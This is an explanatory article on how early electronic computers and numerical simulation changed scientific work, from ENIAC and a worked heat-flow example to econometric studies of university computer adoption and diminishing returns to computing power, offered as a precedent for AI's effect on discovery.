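# Electronic computing and simulation as a precedent for transforming scientific method

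## Scientific calculation and the first electronic computers

Scientists began to use electronic digital computers in the mid-1940s, at first mainly for weapons research and soon afterwards in physics, chemistry, weather forecasting and engineering. Computers took over the work of calculating what a set of equations implies and turning raw measurements into usable results, both of which people had long done with pencils, printed tables and desk calculators. Economists, historians and philosophers disagree about how much and how soon computers sped up science. The question now has practical importance because the spread of computers through the sciences may offer some guide to how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will affect discovery.

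### Calculation before 1945

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. Organized groups of human computers first appeared in the eighteenth century, mostly to prepare astronomical and navigation tables, and by the twentieth century most of their members were women (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, five or six computers at a time sat at tables with electromechanical desk calculators. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into single operations and wrote these out on a form. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives the simple example of averaging two numbers, which takes one row for each number, one for their sum and one for half the sum. Most jobs took from part of a day to a few days, and the group ran the important ones twice to catch mistakes.

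Two kinds of machine could help. The differential analyzer, an analog device, solved differential equations (equations about rates of change) by representing quantities as the continuous motion of mechanical parts. Only a handful existed. Punched-card machines, which IBM sold to businesses for accounting, read numbers from holes in cards and added or multiplied them. Astronomers had adapted them to calculate the motion of the moon. Los Alamos ordered a set to calculate critical masses (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction) for a bomb that would fire one piece of nuclear fuel into another. By the time the machines arrived in April 1944, the laboratory's priorities had begun to shift, and it used them to calculate how a shock wave would compress the core of a different bomb design.

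In that calculation, each trip of the card deck around the machine room advanced the simulated explosion by one small time step and required about a dozen separate machine operations, often with people stepping in. The first problem took three months. Later ones took about three weeks, partly because, as Lewis describes, the operators color-coded the cards so that two or three problems could share the machines. The machines were barely faster than a well-organized room of people. When the physicist Richard Feynman raced the two against each other, they stayed nearly level for two days, until the people got tired.

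The US Army had a similar problem with artillery. Each new gun and shell needed a firing table, a booklet that gave the correct angle for a given distance, and each table required calculating hundreds of trajectories. Just before the war, the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had only a handful of civilians working as computers and one differential analyzer, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *ENIAC World Wide Web*. The computers' work was clerical. In instructions quoted by the historian Bullynck, the computer looks up a logarithm and a square in one table, adds two squares, carries the sum to a second table, and continues in this way down the sheet. Estimates of the labor differ. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts one trajectory at 12 hours with a desk calculator, while *ENIAC simulation*, from the Berlin computing institute ZIB, puts it at up to 40 hours,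 or about 30 minutes on a differential analyzer. Even with the analyzer, a full table could take most of a month.

### ENIAC and the stored program

The army's answer was ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which the University of Pennsylvania dedicated in February 1946. Other groups were building machines at the same time, so whether it was the first electronic computer is open to dispute. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) reports that ENIAC weighed over thirty tons, had 19,000 vacuum tubes and cost $486,804. It did arithmetic with electrical pulses instead of moving gears or relays, so an addition took 200 microseconds and a multiplication 2.6 milliseconds. A shell trajectory took 30 seconds, 1,440 times faster than the lower of the two estimates for a desk calculator.

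ENIAC was fast, but it could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers at once, and setting up and checking a new problem took weeks because operators programmed the machine by plugging cables and setting switches. Early in 1948, at the suggestion of the mathematician John von Neumann, engineers converted it to run from instructions set on banks of switches, so operators no longer had to move the cables. It went on to calculate problems in atomic energy, cosmic rays and wind-tunnel design, as well as the first computed weather forecasts in 1950, before the army switched it off in 1955. Its successors were stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in the same memory as their numbers, so a user can change problems by loading new instructions. Nearly all later computers work this way, including those that American universities acquired over the next two decades.

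In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus made the standard estimates of how fast these machines improved. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The best machines before the Second World War worked at 10 to 100 times that speed, after decades of improvement at about 3 percent a year. Improvement sped up in about 1944, and from then until 1980 the cost of a computation halved roughly every two years.

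In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, the Northwestern University economists Aldighieri and Malpassi cite Nordhaus for a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computations per second between 1945 and 1970. This figure is best read as an order of magnitude, since it depends heavily on which machines are compared. In Nordhaus's table, the median device of the 1960s is about 1,750 times as powerful as that of the 1940s, and the median device of the 1970s about 45,000 times. An earlier version of his study, *The Progress of Computing*, rates individual machines. It puts the CDC 6600, a leading scientific computer of 1964, at about 24,000 times the power of ENIAC, but more than ten million times that of the Harvard Mark I, a relay machine of 1944.

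The same list shows that speed alone can be a misleading measure. EDSAC, a stored-program machine running at Cambridge University in 1949, performed 710 additions a second, a seventh of ENIAC's rate. But it had about 28 times the memory, and the two machines have nearly equal scores on the index. Such indexes also leave out the weeks of rewiring that a stored program saved.

### How a simulation works

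Numerical simulation means computing how a system behaves by solving its equations approximately, step by step, with numbers. A cooling rod is enough to show the method. Take a copper rod half a meter long, wrapped so that no heat escapes. Someone has heated the middle fifth to 100 °C, and the rest is at 20 °C. The equation for heat flow along the rod is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is position and α measures how readily heat spreads through the metal. The equation holds at every point and every instant, and a machine can do arithmetic only on a finite list of numbers. Discretization closes the gap by replacing continuous space and time with a finite grid and finite time steps. Here the rod becomes five cells of 10 centimeters, each with a single temperature, and time advances in steps of about 22 seconds. The equation then turns into a rule for updating each cell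 from its neighbors:

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + r (Tᵢ₋₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁), with r = αΔt/Δx²

Δt is the time step and Δx is the width of a cell. With these values r is one quarter, so each step moves a quarter of the temperature difference between two neighbors from the hotter cell to the colder one. The end cells have only one neighbor each.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
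| Start | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| After step 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After step 2 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Exact solution at the same time | 26.0 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 39.3 | 26.0 |

In the first step the middle cell is 80 degrees hotter than each neighbor, so it loses 20 degrees to each and falls to 60. In the second step it loses 5 to each and falls to 50. Cell 2 gains 5 degrees from the middle cell and loses 5 to cell 1, so it stays at 40. Each step takes sixteen additions or subtractions and five multiplications. This would take Nordhaus's standard person about eight and a half minutes and ENIAC, once wired, about 16 milliseconds.

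Two different things can go wrong, and scientists check for them separately. Verification asks whether the code solves its equations correctly. The last row of the table is one such check: this rod is simple enough to have an exact solution, and after two steps the grid is within about one degree of it. Another check is that the five temperatures must always add up to 180, since no heat leaves. A single check can mislead, though. If the time step is four times as long, r becomes 1, and after one step the middle of the rod stands at −60 °C with 100 °C on either side. That is absurd, yet the temperatures still add up to 180. (The scheme is stable only while r is no more than one half.)

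Validation means checking whether the equations match the world, which requires measurements, such as thermometer readings from a real rod. Suppose the real rod has no wrapping. The simulation predicts that it will settle at an even 36 °C and stay there, but the actual rod keeps losing heat to the air until it reaches room temperature. A faster computer would not correct the prediction, because the arithmetic is already right and the error comes from leaving the air out of the equation.

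Finer detail also requires much more arithmetic. Cells half as wide need a time step a quarter as long to keep the scheme stable, so the work for the rod rises eightfold. For a solid block, which needs finer cells in all three directions, it rises 32-fold. Making the block's grid ten times finer in each direction takes 100,000 times as much arithmetic, so the whole improvement that Aldighieri and Malpassi cite for 1945 to 1970 would allow one such refinement. The work grows more slowly for some equations, but the general pattern explains why users of simulation so often find their machines too small.

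Researchers turn to simulation when the equations have no exact solution that anyone can write down, as with an exploding bomb or a moving atmosphere. Few need a computer for a copper rod. In *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2018) distinguishes two traditions in defining simulation, either of which would cover the rod. One emphasizes running a mathematical model on a machine, and the other emphasizes the simulation's capacity to represent a real system.

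### Data reduction

The other main use of computers in science is data reduction, which turns raw measurements into the few quantities that a scientist analyzes. It too was first done by hand. The memoir *My Early Experiences with Scientific Computation* describes a job at NACA, NASA's predecessor, calculating the loads on fighter planes from raw accelerometer and pressure-gauge readings with slide rules, charts and desk calculators. Electronic computers made much larger jobs possible. At Cambridge, EDSAC processed X-ray measurements of crystals on an unprecedented scale, and this work was the basis for the first three-dimensional structures of proteins.

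A simulation can be wrong because its equations are wrong, while data reduction is limited by the instrument and by the choices people make when cleaning its readings. Neither dominated early scientific computing. Aldighieri and Malpassi sorted about 31,000 papers from 1950 to 1970 that used or mentioned computers, and found that 22.2 percent involved numerical computation, 21.3 percent simulation and dynamic modeling, and 19.3 percent statistical analysis.

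### Measures of progress

The claim that computers sped up science requires a measure of scientific progress, and the usual measures capture different things. The number of papers is the simplest, but it rises whenever papers become easier to produce, whether or not they contain more. Citations record how much other researchers use a paper, so a paper describing a useful program or method can be cited for decades even if it reports no finding about nature. Patents record inventions that somebody thought worth protecting, so they cover a good deal of engineering but almost nothing of astronomy or weather forecasting.

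Predictive skill is a different sort of measure because it depends on comparing predictions with what actually happens. It measures how much a prediction improves on a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. If assuming that tomorrow will be like today misses the temperature by 4 degrees on average and a forecast misses it by 3, the forecast has removed a quarter of the error, and one common scale gives it a skill of 0.25. Skill can change independently of the number of papers published, so a weather service can improve its forecasts every year while publishing very little. Studies of research output seldom measure predictive skill. Aldighieri and Malpassi examine papers, citations, the novelty of reference lists and citations from patents, among other things, but none of these shows whether a prediction came true.

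Three views of the computing precedent rest on different parts of this evidence. The first is that gains came quickly wherever calculation had been the obstacle, because scientists already had problems they knew how to pose but had no practical way to calculate. The second is that gains came slowly and with difficulty, because laboratories had to reorganize their work around the machines and each further improvement in results took much more computing. The third is that simulation is a new kind of science alongside theory and experiment, in which case counts of papers or of hours saved miss most of what changed. It is also unclear whether any of this carries over to AI, which may relieve different bottlenecks from the ones that ENIAC and its successors removed.

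## The case that computers raised research output quickly

The view that computers raised research output quickly rests on a backlog of problems that scientists could already solve in principle but could not calculate in practice. Aldighieri and Malpassi call this backlog latent demand and argue that, because of it, nobody had to think of new questions first. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published a full method for calculating the weather, but nobody produced a successful forecast that way until 1950. Physicists had known the laws behind chemical bonding since the 1920s but could rarely solve the equations.

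Another example is the structure of myoglobin, a protein that binds oxygen in muscle. X-rays passing through a crystal of the protein leave a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to one wave, and adding up the waves gives a map of where the atoms are. Crystallographers could do this by hand for small molecules, but a myoglobin crystal gives at least 25,000 spots. Kendrew (1962), in *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, recalled that in 1955 no computer was fast enough to add up so many waves.

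His group at Cambridge therefore worked in stages. In 1957 it used 400 spots and the EDSAC computer to make a blurred map, on which the protein looked like a string of joined rods. In 1959 it used nearly 10,000 spots and a faster machine, EDSAC II, which calculated the electron density at about 100,000 points in about 12 hours. Without shortcuts, that calculation would require adding up about a billion terms, which would take Nordhaus's standard person roughly 2,500 years.

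Besides the calculations, Kendrew's group faced the problem that X-ray photographs recorded how strong each wave was but not how the waves lined up. Kendrew saw no real hope of a solution until his colleague Max Perutz showed that attaching heavy atoms to the protein could supply the missing information. The group then tried several hundred compounds to find two or three that attached properly, and measured about a quarter of a million spots for the 1959 map. In 1962, Kendrew still thought that a dependable way of attaching heavy atoms would do more than anything else to open up the field. Computing also took time to spread. According to the University of Illinois, Cambridge was one of only three or four places in the world with a fast stored-program computer in 1951, and Kendrew remembered a lag of several years before all crystallographers used computers.

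A single protein example cannot show how common such gains were, or how much research would have grown without computers. Aldighieri and Malpassi investigated both questions by comparing American universities that acquired computers at different times.

### The spread of campus computers

In 1951, MIT and George Washington University became the first American universities to get digital computers, according to Aldighieri and Malpassi. By 1969, all 184 universities in their sample had at least one. It took this long mainly because computers were expensive. A UNIVAC I, one of the first commercial machines, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars. Of the 16 universities that had computers before 1955, 12 had built their own. The cheaper IBM 650 then became the first computer at 49 universities.

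The date a university got its computer often depended on who would pay for it. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. About half of all installations were in shared computer centers, partly because the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund a machine only if the whole campus could use it.

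Working on another university's computer was difficult. In a 1965 grant proposal, Oregon State University complained that its link to a machine in Los Angeles allowed at most an hour and a half of data transmission a day, and that several of its faculty had traveled there to fix their programs. A scientist's access to computing therefore depended heavily on where he or she worked, which is what makes a comparison between universities possible. (Later studies of computer networks and supercomputers deal with researchers who already had computers.)

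Aldighieri and Malpassi collected records of 2,200 computer installations from old surveys, trade magazines and university archives. They have direct evidence of the installation date for 74 percent of them. For the rest, they use the year a machine first appears in a survey, so some computers arrived earlier than their recorded dates. As a check, they searched published papers for machines by name. Mentions of Northwestern's IBM 650, for instance, begin at about the time it was installed.

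They linked these records to about 650,000 papers that researchers at the 184 universities published between 1940 and 1970. The papers come from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, and 73 percent have searchable text. Coverage is patchy, since only about a tenth of the database's papers from those years list an author's institution.

### Which subjects relied on hand calculation

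If latent demand explains the gains, they should be largest in the subfields that had done the most calculating by hand. Aldighieri and Malpassi scored each subfield by the share of its papers from 1940 to 1944 that contained terms such as "computed by hand", "desk calculator", "slide rule" and "least squares". They then split the subfields in each broad domain, such as the physical sciences, into those above and below the median score.

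It matters that the score is based on papers from the 1940s, because a score based on 1960s papers would pick out subjects that were booming for any reason, including new money, and the boom would then be attributed to computers. The 1940s score also predicts fairly well which fields used computers later. It accounts for 72 percent of the variation in computer use in the early 1960s across 26 broad fields, and 36 percent across 252 narrower subfields, but it predicts very little in the life and health sciences.

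The list of terms is broad, however, and includes "differential equation" and "maximum likelihood", which a mathematician might use without needing heavy arithmetic. The score therefore partly measures how mathematical a subject was, and mathematical subjects may have grown after the war for other reasons.

### The triple-difference design

The main comparison is called a triple difference because it combines three contrasts: before and after, between subjects, and between universities. The counts below are invented. University A installs a computer between the two dates, and University B has none at either date.

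| Papers per year (invented) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A, calculation-heavy subjects | 100 | 180 | 1.80 times |
| University A, other subjects | 200 | 300 | 1.50 times |
| University B, calculation-heavy subjects | 50 | 65 | 1.30 times |
| University B, other subjects | 80 | 100 | 1.25 times |

Calculation-heavy subjects at University A grew by 80 percent, but the computer cannot explain all of that growth, because the university's other subjects grew by 50 percent. Perhaps the university hired more staff everywhere. Dividing 1.80 by 1.50 removes anything that helped all subjects equally and leaves 1.20, so the calculation-heavy subjects grew by 20 percent relative to the others. At University B, which had no computer, they grew by 4 percent relative to the others (1.30 divided by 1.25), presumably because of a national trend. Dividing 1.20 by 1.04 removes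 that trend and leaves about 1.15, so the estimated effect of the computer is about 15 percent.

Aldighieri and Malpassi do this with natural logarithms, which turn the divisions into subtractions. The logarithm of 1.20 is 0.182 and that of 1.04 is 0.039, so the effect is the difference, 0.143. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power and subtracting 1 turns the log effect back into a percentage. e^0.143 is 1.15, which gives the same 15 percent. Their estimate for citations in the physical sciences is a log effect of 0.20, or 22 percent, because e^0.20 is 1.22.

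The real calculation covers all 184 universities and gives a separate estimate for each year before and after installation. It depends on the assumption that, without the computer, the gap between the two groups of subjects would have changed at University A as it did at University B.

### The size of the gains

Universities began publishing more papers that mention computers as soon as they installed one. Aldighieri and Malpassi estimate that by the tenth year, a university was publishing about 25 more of these papers a year than it would have without the computer. That is roughly a tenth of the 228 searchable papers the average university published each year.

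Total output also rose. Ten years after installation, calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences produced 15 percent more papers relative to other physical sciences, and each paper received 22 percent more citations. In the social sciences, the increases were 10 percent for papers and 32 percent for citations. The number of papers among the most-cited 1 percent of their subfield rose much less, by about 2 percent in the physical sciences.

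Estimates for the life and health sciences were noisy and showed no clear effect. This is only weak evidence that computers did nothing there, because the design relies on a score that separates heavy users of computing from light ones, and the 1940s score barely does so in those sciences.

A gain of 15 percent over ten years is about 1.4 percent a year, while computer speed rose by several orders of magnitude in the same period. The gain is still fast compared with what theorists usually expect of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose benefits are delayed by decades while organizations adapt. But the ten years are counted from when a university installed its first computer, which for many was more than ten years after ENIAC.

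The kind of research changed as well. Aldighieri and Malpassi used a language model to sort 177,243 papers by method, then trained a simpler program to classify others. After computers were installed, the share of empirical papers fell, although their number kept growing, and the shares of simulation and methods papers rose. Simulation remained rare, at about 1 percent of all papers from 1951 to 1969, compared with 48 percent for empirical work. Empirical researchers who used computers did so mostly to process measurements, such as recordings of children's heart sounds in a study that screened for heart disease.

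### Relative and absolute gains

A triple difference measures only how much more one group of subjects grows than another. If the computer at University A also helped its other subjects, their 50 percent growth includes that help, and the estimate is too low. If scientists simply moved from one group of subjects to the other, the estimate would be positive even though the university published nothing extra.

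To measure absolute gains, Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimated the effect on each subfield separately, without subtracting the others. They found increases in almost every subfield, which counts against the idea that the computer merely moved scientists between subfields. The increases were larger in subfields that had relied more on hand calculation. The table compares subfields near the 90th percentile of prior reliance with those near the 10th. It includes their earlier estimates, presented in March 2026, two months before the later ones. The last column divides one growth factor by the other (1.31 by 1.17, for example).

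| Estimated increase after installation | 90th percentile | 10th percentile | Lead of the 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, March 2026 | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| Papers, May 2026 | 31% | 17% | 12% |
| Citations per paper, March 2026 | 29% | 12% | 15% |
| Citations per paper, May 2026 | 51% | 24% | 22% |

The absolute gains changed considerably between the two versions, but the lead in papers hardly changed and is close to the triple-difference results, so the relative figure for papers is more dependable. Latent demand does not easily account for the 17 percent gain in subjects that had done little calculating. Computers may have helped these subjects in some other way, or something else may have arrived at the university at about the same time.

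### Evidence from old references

Aldighieri and Malpassi test for latent demand in a second way. If computers let scientists return to old problems, papers that used computers should cite older work, especially work that other researchers had long ignored. The oldest reference in a computer paper is about 1.3 years older than in similar papers, against an average of 20 years. The most recent reference is slightly newer.

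The ages of the oldest and newest references prove little on their own, because a longer list will tend to have both an older oldest entry and a newer newest one by chance. Computer papers list about two more references than other papers, which average between five and six. Better evidence comes from a standard score for "sleeping beauties", papers that attract few citations for years and then many. The score measures how long and how deep the quiet period was, and its average for the references in computer papers is about 20 percent higher than in other papers. A longer list does not in itself raise an average, so this result fits the idea that computers revived old lines of work.

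### Other explanations for the gains

Scientists who took up computers published about four times as many papers over their careers as others of the same generation, subject and university. They were already ahead before their universities had a computer, with about 25 percent more papers and 80 percent more citations. (Aldighieri and Malpassi give 22 and 60 percent, which are roughly the log effects, 0.227 and 0.592, not converted to percentages.) Comparing users with non-users would therefore exaggerate the computers' effect. The triple difference avoids this because it compares whole universities, regardless of who used the computer.

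The increase in papers does not show that individual scientists became more productive. After computers were installed, the average number of authors in a calculation-heavy physical subfield rose by about 1.5 relative to other subfields, so some of the extra papers probably came from additional researchers. In an earlier presentation of the project, *General Purpose Technologies and the Evolution of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2025) reported that their estimates for individual authors were inconclusive.

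The same presentation raised the plausible concern, which would threaten the whole design, that universities may have bought computers while investing more in particular fields. In reply, it noted that money for computers often came from donations or equipment grants rather than general research budgets. A funding increase for the whole university cancels out when groups of subjects are compared, and a national increase for physics cancels out when universities are compared. Extra money could therefore explain the result only if it arrived at a particular university along with its computer and favored the subjects that had done the most hand calculation in the early 1940s.

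That possibility is narrow but not far-fetched. A sponsor like the Atomic Energy Commission, which helped New York University get its UNIVAC, had reasons to pay for physicists and mathematicians as well as a machine. Ruling it out would require records of research grants by department.

The results also depend on the statistical method. In the regression economists traditionally used for such data, installing a computer appears to reduce the number of papers mentioning computers by about 2 a year. Two newer methods both give an increase of 5.4, averaged over the years after installation. The older regression goes wrong because it compares universities just getting computers with those that already have them. Suppose an early adopter goes from 5 computer papers a year to 15 while a newcomer goes from none to 3. The newcomer gained 3 papers and the early adopter gained 10, so the comparison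 makes the newcomer's computer appear to have reduced its output by 7. The newer methods compare each university only with those that have yet to get a computer. They are clearly right here, since getting a computer can hardly make scientists mention computers less.

Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so estimates for the tenth year after a computer arrived can come only from comparing universities that had one by 1958 with others that waited more than ten years longer. Two such universities probably differed in many other ways. The comparison assumes that research output in their subjects would have followed similar trends without the computer, which is harder to believe over a decade than over two or three years.

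### Papers, patents and discovery

Even if computers caused the increase, more papers may not mean more discovery. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that citations rose along with papers. If computers had only made papers easier to produce, they argue, the average paper should have become less useful and drawn fewer citations.

In an analysis of citations, later researchers cited computer papers more often as the source of a method or concept, and less often as evidence for a fact, than they cited similar papers without computers.

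Papers that mention computers received on average 0.24 more citations from patents than other papers, almost as much as the overall average of 0.26. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be zero or more than twice as large, so patent citations don't show whether computers led to more useful inventions.

Computer papers score no higher than other papers on a measure called disruption, and this negative result is clearer because the estimate is precise. A paper's disruption score is high when later researchers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which is meant to show that it has replaced that work. The result is roughly what we would expect from latent demand, since scientists who finally carry out a calculation that others planned decades earlier are extending that work rather than replacing it.

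## The case that returns to computing are slow and costly

The universities in Aldighieri and Malpassi's study gained within ten years of installing a computer. Two bodies of work suggest such quick gains are unusual. Economic historians have found that general-purpose technologies bring gains only after people have spent decades rebuilding their work around them. Researchers who measure accuracy have found that each further improvement takes many times more computing than the last, so progress stays steady only while computing keeps getting much cheaper.

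### The dynamo and the computer

The usual historical parallel is factory electrification. Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, electric motors still made up less than half of 1 percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of that decade. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and passed one half only around 1919. The productivity gains came later still. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output relative to the labor and capital used grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

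Most of the delay came from the factories. Older plants ran their machines from long overhead shafts turned by steam or water power. Owners whose buildings were still usable often added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which saved relatively little. The large savings came from giving every machine its own motor. Factories could then do without the shafts, so buildings could be lighter and only one story tall, and engineers could arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. But few owners would tear down a working factory to get these benefits.

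The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, whom David and Wright quote, generalized the point by arguing that a general-purpose technology opens up opportunities that its users must make their own inventions to exploit. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models this mathematically in two phases. Productivity grows slowly or even falls until enough complementary investments are in place, and then its growth accelerates. In a laboratory, those investments might include trained programmers, shared software and instruments that produce machine-readable data.

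Computers seemed to fit the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By David's figures, American output per combined unit of labor and capital grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989.

Computers did appear in the productivity statistics in the late 1990s, half a century after ENIAC. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) found that growth in output per hour rose from 1.53 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.57 percent in 1996–99, and attributed about two-thirds of the increase to the use and production of information technology. The boost lasted until 2004. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that the technology's contribution to that growth then fell back to 0.64 percentage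 points a year, slightly less than in 1974–95.

That last comparison weakens the paradox because it means computers and related equipment were already adding to growth when Solow was writing. A simpler explanation for the delay, among several that Triplett (1999) lists in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, is that computers were a small part of the economy's equipment. David's own figures show that they provided 0.56 percent of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990. David and Wright attribute the 1920s surge only partly to electrification. They also credit a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration ended, and they warn against using the resemblance between dynamos and computers as a forecast.

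The historical argument applies to science by analogy, since these statistics cover businesses, where arithmetic was usually a small part of the work. Arithmetic was a much larger part of crystallography. Long delays are more plausible in fields where calculation was only one of many steps in the research.

### Computing power and performance in five fields

The argument about diminishing returns has more direct evidence. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They measured computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second, in Go, weather prediction and oil exploration by arithmetic operations per second, and in protein structure prediction by the total computing used for a prediction.

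| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating (based on results against rated opponents) | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error | 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | Match to the measured structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
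| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The paper's headline finding, that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields, comes from the last column. The column shows only how closely performance followed computing power, which doesn't prove that computing caused that share of the gains.

The five estimates vary in reliability. The protein figure rests on five data points. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but had to drop three because their data were sparse or implausible, leaving only BP. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so a gain of 43 points per tenfold increase would total nearly 230 percentage points on a scale that stops at 100. The estimate works only because the same calculation subtracts 14 points every year for drilling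 getting harder. The chess and weather records are longer and much more believable.

### Power laws and logarithmic returns

Economists usually assume that output follows a power law, *Y = aC^γ*, where *Y* is output and *C* is computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power then multiplies output by 10^γ, so output doubles each time if γ is 0.3. If output instead grows logarithmically, *Y = a + b* log₁₀*C*, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, *b*. If the first tenfold increase raises output from 100 to 200 under both formulas, two more tenfold increases raise it to 800 under the power law and 400 under the logarithmic one.

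Thompson and colleagues fitted both versions to forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, and favor the logarithmic one. The table uses their equations for the three-day temperature error. A gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations a second.

| Computing power (gigaflops) | Error, logarithmic fit (°F) | Error, power-law fit (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 4.62 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 4.26 |
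| 1,000 | 4.01 | 3.92 |
| 1 million | 3.02 | 3.07 |
| 1 trillion | 1.04 | 1.88 |

Between 1 and 1 million gigaflops, the two versions differ by less than a tenth of a degree. They fit the records about equally well (94 and 92 percent of the variation), so the records are not enough to tell which is right. The logarithmic version cannot hold indefinitely, because it predicts zero error at a little over 10¹⁵ gigaflops and negative error beyond that.

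The return is very weak on either version. Ten times the computing reduces the error by about a third of a degree, or 8 percent. The power-law exponents in the five fields run from 0.02 to 0.11, while Thompson and colleagues cite 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of ordinary physical capital on national output. Each successive third of a degree in the table also takes more computing, with the first requiring 9 extra gigaflops, the second 90 and the third 900.

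### The cost of a finer grid

Part of the reason is that a finer grid requires much more computation. In a simulation of moving air, a disturbance should cross no more than about one cell per time step, so halving the width of the cells means halving the time step too. (Heat flow, as in the copper rod, needs even shorter steps.) A box with 100 cells in each direction has a million cells, and running it for 1,000 steps takes a billion cell updates. Halving the spacing gives 8 million cells and 2,000 steps, or 16 billion updates, because the work doubles once for each of the three directions in space and once for time.

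Halving a weather model's grid spacing in all three directions, and its time step to match, takes 16 times the work, so a machine ten times faster allows cells only about 1.8 times finer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced its spacing from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016. Refining all three directions and the time step that much would take about 300,000 times the work. Thompson and colleagues use a factor of eight for each halving, which is right if, for example, the number of vertical layers stays the same. With that factor, the increase is about 13,000-fold.

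The computing needed for finer grids explains only part of the poor returns in the table. If a forecast's error shrank in proportion to the width of its cells, ten times the computing would remove 44 percent of it. The actual reduction was 8 percent, so much of the error probably has other sources. One is imperfect measurement of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast, because small errors there can grow into large ones. To see how much these errors matter, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100.

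Chess shows logarithmic returns more directly. If a player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million. Each tenfold increase in computing speed lets the player look one move further ahead.

### Better algorithms

The main reply is that better algorithms can do the same job with less arithmetic, so scientists don't have to wait for faster machines. A standard example is the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric field around a set of charges. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) compares decades of improvement in methods for solving it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. On a grid of 64 cells in each direction, better methods reduced the work about 16 million-fold, as large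 a gain as chips made over an equivalent period.

On finer grids, the algorithms provide the larger gain. With *n* cells in each direction, the work grew as *n*⁷ for an early method and grows as *n*³ for the best modern ones. The modern methods therefore reduce the work by a factor of *n*⁴, which is about 16.8 million for *n* = 64 and 268 million for *n* = 128.

Broader surveys report less dramatic results. A 2013 review by the researcher Katja Grace covered areas including chess, physics simulation and optimization, and found algorithmic gains 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats her warning that these figures are probably optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract attention and are easier to measure. Even chess, one of Thompson and colleagues' own cases, offers some evidence of algorithmic gains. They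 cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat him.

Gains from better algorithms are very uneven. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier survey of 113 standard computing problems (Neil Thompson co-wrote both). For 30 to 43 percent of those problems, algorithms improved at least as fast as Moore's law, but about half barely improved. In the paper's own survey of 118 problems, only about 20 percent had benefited from methods that accept a small error in exchange for speed. So a scientist can't count on a better algorithm for a particular problem.

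### Separating computing from better data and theory

Algorithms also complicate the figure of 49 to 94 percent. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation in its logarithm in Thompson and colleagues' data. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as satellite coverage or the theory of clouds, would therefore track forecast accuracy almost as well.

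One way around this is to test whether performance improved more when computing power jumped, which compares changes instead of levels. When Thompson and colleagues did this, most of the estimates shrank. The gain per tenfold increase in computing power fell from 0.33 to 0.21°F for three-day forecasts, from 43 to 22 points for oil and from 242 to 93 points for chess. The chess estimate was no longer statistically significant, and none of the estimates for forecasts four to seven days ahead was significant. The test is harsh because it misses any benefit that takes programmers time to exploit.

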